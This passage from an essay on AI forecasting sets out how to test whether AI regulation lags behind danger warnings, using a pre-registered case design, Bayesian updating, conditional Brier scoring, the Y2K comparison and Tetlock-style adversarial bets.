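| Time limit | The day any model reaches the danger level, or 18 months after the trigger if none has |
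| Comparison cases | The same abilities in other countries, and abilities for which no warning has appeared |
| Result that would refute the assumption | The rule comes first in at least seven of ten decided cases |

A bill, a speech or a voluntary promise would not count as a response. Assessors who don't know the dates would judge whether each rule covers the ability. If 18 months pass with neither a rule nor a model at the danger level, the case would be undecided and wouldn't count towards the ten. The comparison cases would show how often governments adopt such rules without a warning, so that researchers don't credit the warning with a law that would have passed anyway.

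Suppose a believer in the lag predicts that rules will come first in 30% of cases, and a sceptic predicts 70%. If the believer is right, rules would come first in seven or more of ten cases only about 1% of the time. Exactly seven would be about 30 times as likely if the sceptic is right, so a reader who had been 80% confident in the believer's figure should lower that confidence to 12%. Three or fewer would be equally strong evidence against the sceptic, and four to six would not settle the question.

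This calculation treats the ten cases as independent, but one broad law could settle them all at once. Researchers would then have only one case, no matter how many abilities the law covered. Companies also control much of the evidence. If a company delayed publishing a warning, researchers would start measuring its government's response time too late and could conclude that the government acted faster than it did.

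Two events from 2026 show why the definition of a response matters. The government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, so the executive can act very fast when it already has the legal power. But the order would fail the test because it limited who could use the model and did not stop the company from using it internally. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how badly designed experiments at AI companies that summer led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. In October, MacCarthy and Beier were still calling for legal measures to make development itself safe.

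If researchers registered the test in early 2027 and accepted triggers until June 2028, the last case would close in December 2029, which might be too late. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless development was deliberately and substantially slowed. If the forecast is right, models could reach several danger levels before enough cases had closed to show anything.

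### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can look wrong because people acted on it, as may have happened with President Kennedy's warning about nuclear proliferation. Conditional forecasts partly solve this problem. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of disaster without a treaty, a 5% chance with one, and a 30% chance that governments sign. The overall forecast is 29.5%. If governments sign and no disaster follows, an ordinary Brier score based on the 29.5% penalises the forecaster slightly, as if the warning had been exaggerated. Conditional scoring uses only the 5%, so the forecaster isn't penalised for predicting a higher risk without a treaty.

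But the forecaster can't get credit for the 40% either. A rival who thought the chance was 1% with or without a treaty would score slightly better, and nobody could tell from the scores whether the treaty had prevented anything.

Researchers can sometimes test a warning by comparing places that acted on it with places that did little. Before 2000, programmers warned that many computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. Some countries spent heavily on repairs and had few serious problems. Italy and South Korea spent much less and also had few, which suggests that the danger was smaller than people had feared. However, both countries also benefited from software that companies had repaired elsewhere. The same comparison isn't possible for a warning about superintelligence, because a disaster caused by one country could kill people in all of them.

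### Bets between rival schools

Defenders of any large theory can explain away an awkward result, so Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools agree on the terms of a test in advance. Each side first has to state the other's argument to the other's satisfaction. The two sides then design a study together, limit the excuses they may use later, and say how likely each result is and how far it would change their minds. In one example, sceptics of long-range forecasting give a 10% chance that experts will show a clear advantage in forecasts beyond 25 years, and their opponents give 50%. If the advantage appears, the odds should shift fivefold in favour of the opponents' view.

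The two sides also take turns choosing questions that they expect the other to get wrong, so that neither can fill the study with questions it would easily win. Reviewers then fill in what Tetlock and colleagues call "Lakatosian scorecards", after the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. They grade how forcefully each side dismisses results that go against it and whether it offers new, testable predictions. A side fails if it goes back on its bet without giving a testable reason.

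The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor have already written a joint statement, so they could plausibly agree on a bet about lag. Suppose seven of ten rules then came first, and a believer in the lag replied that the rules were too weak. Reviewers would mark this as an evasion, because the believer had already approved the definition of a response. They would give the reply some credit if the believer also predicted how many of those rules a government would enforce within a year.

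The only penalty is to a person's reputation, and reviewers may disagree about what counts as dogmatism. Public bets may also be hard to arrange, because a public scorecard would remove the anonymity that Tetlock promised experts in his first project.
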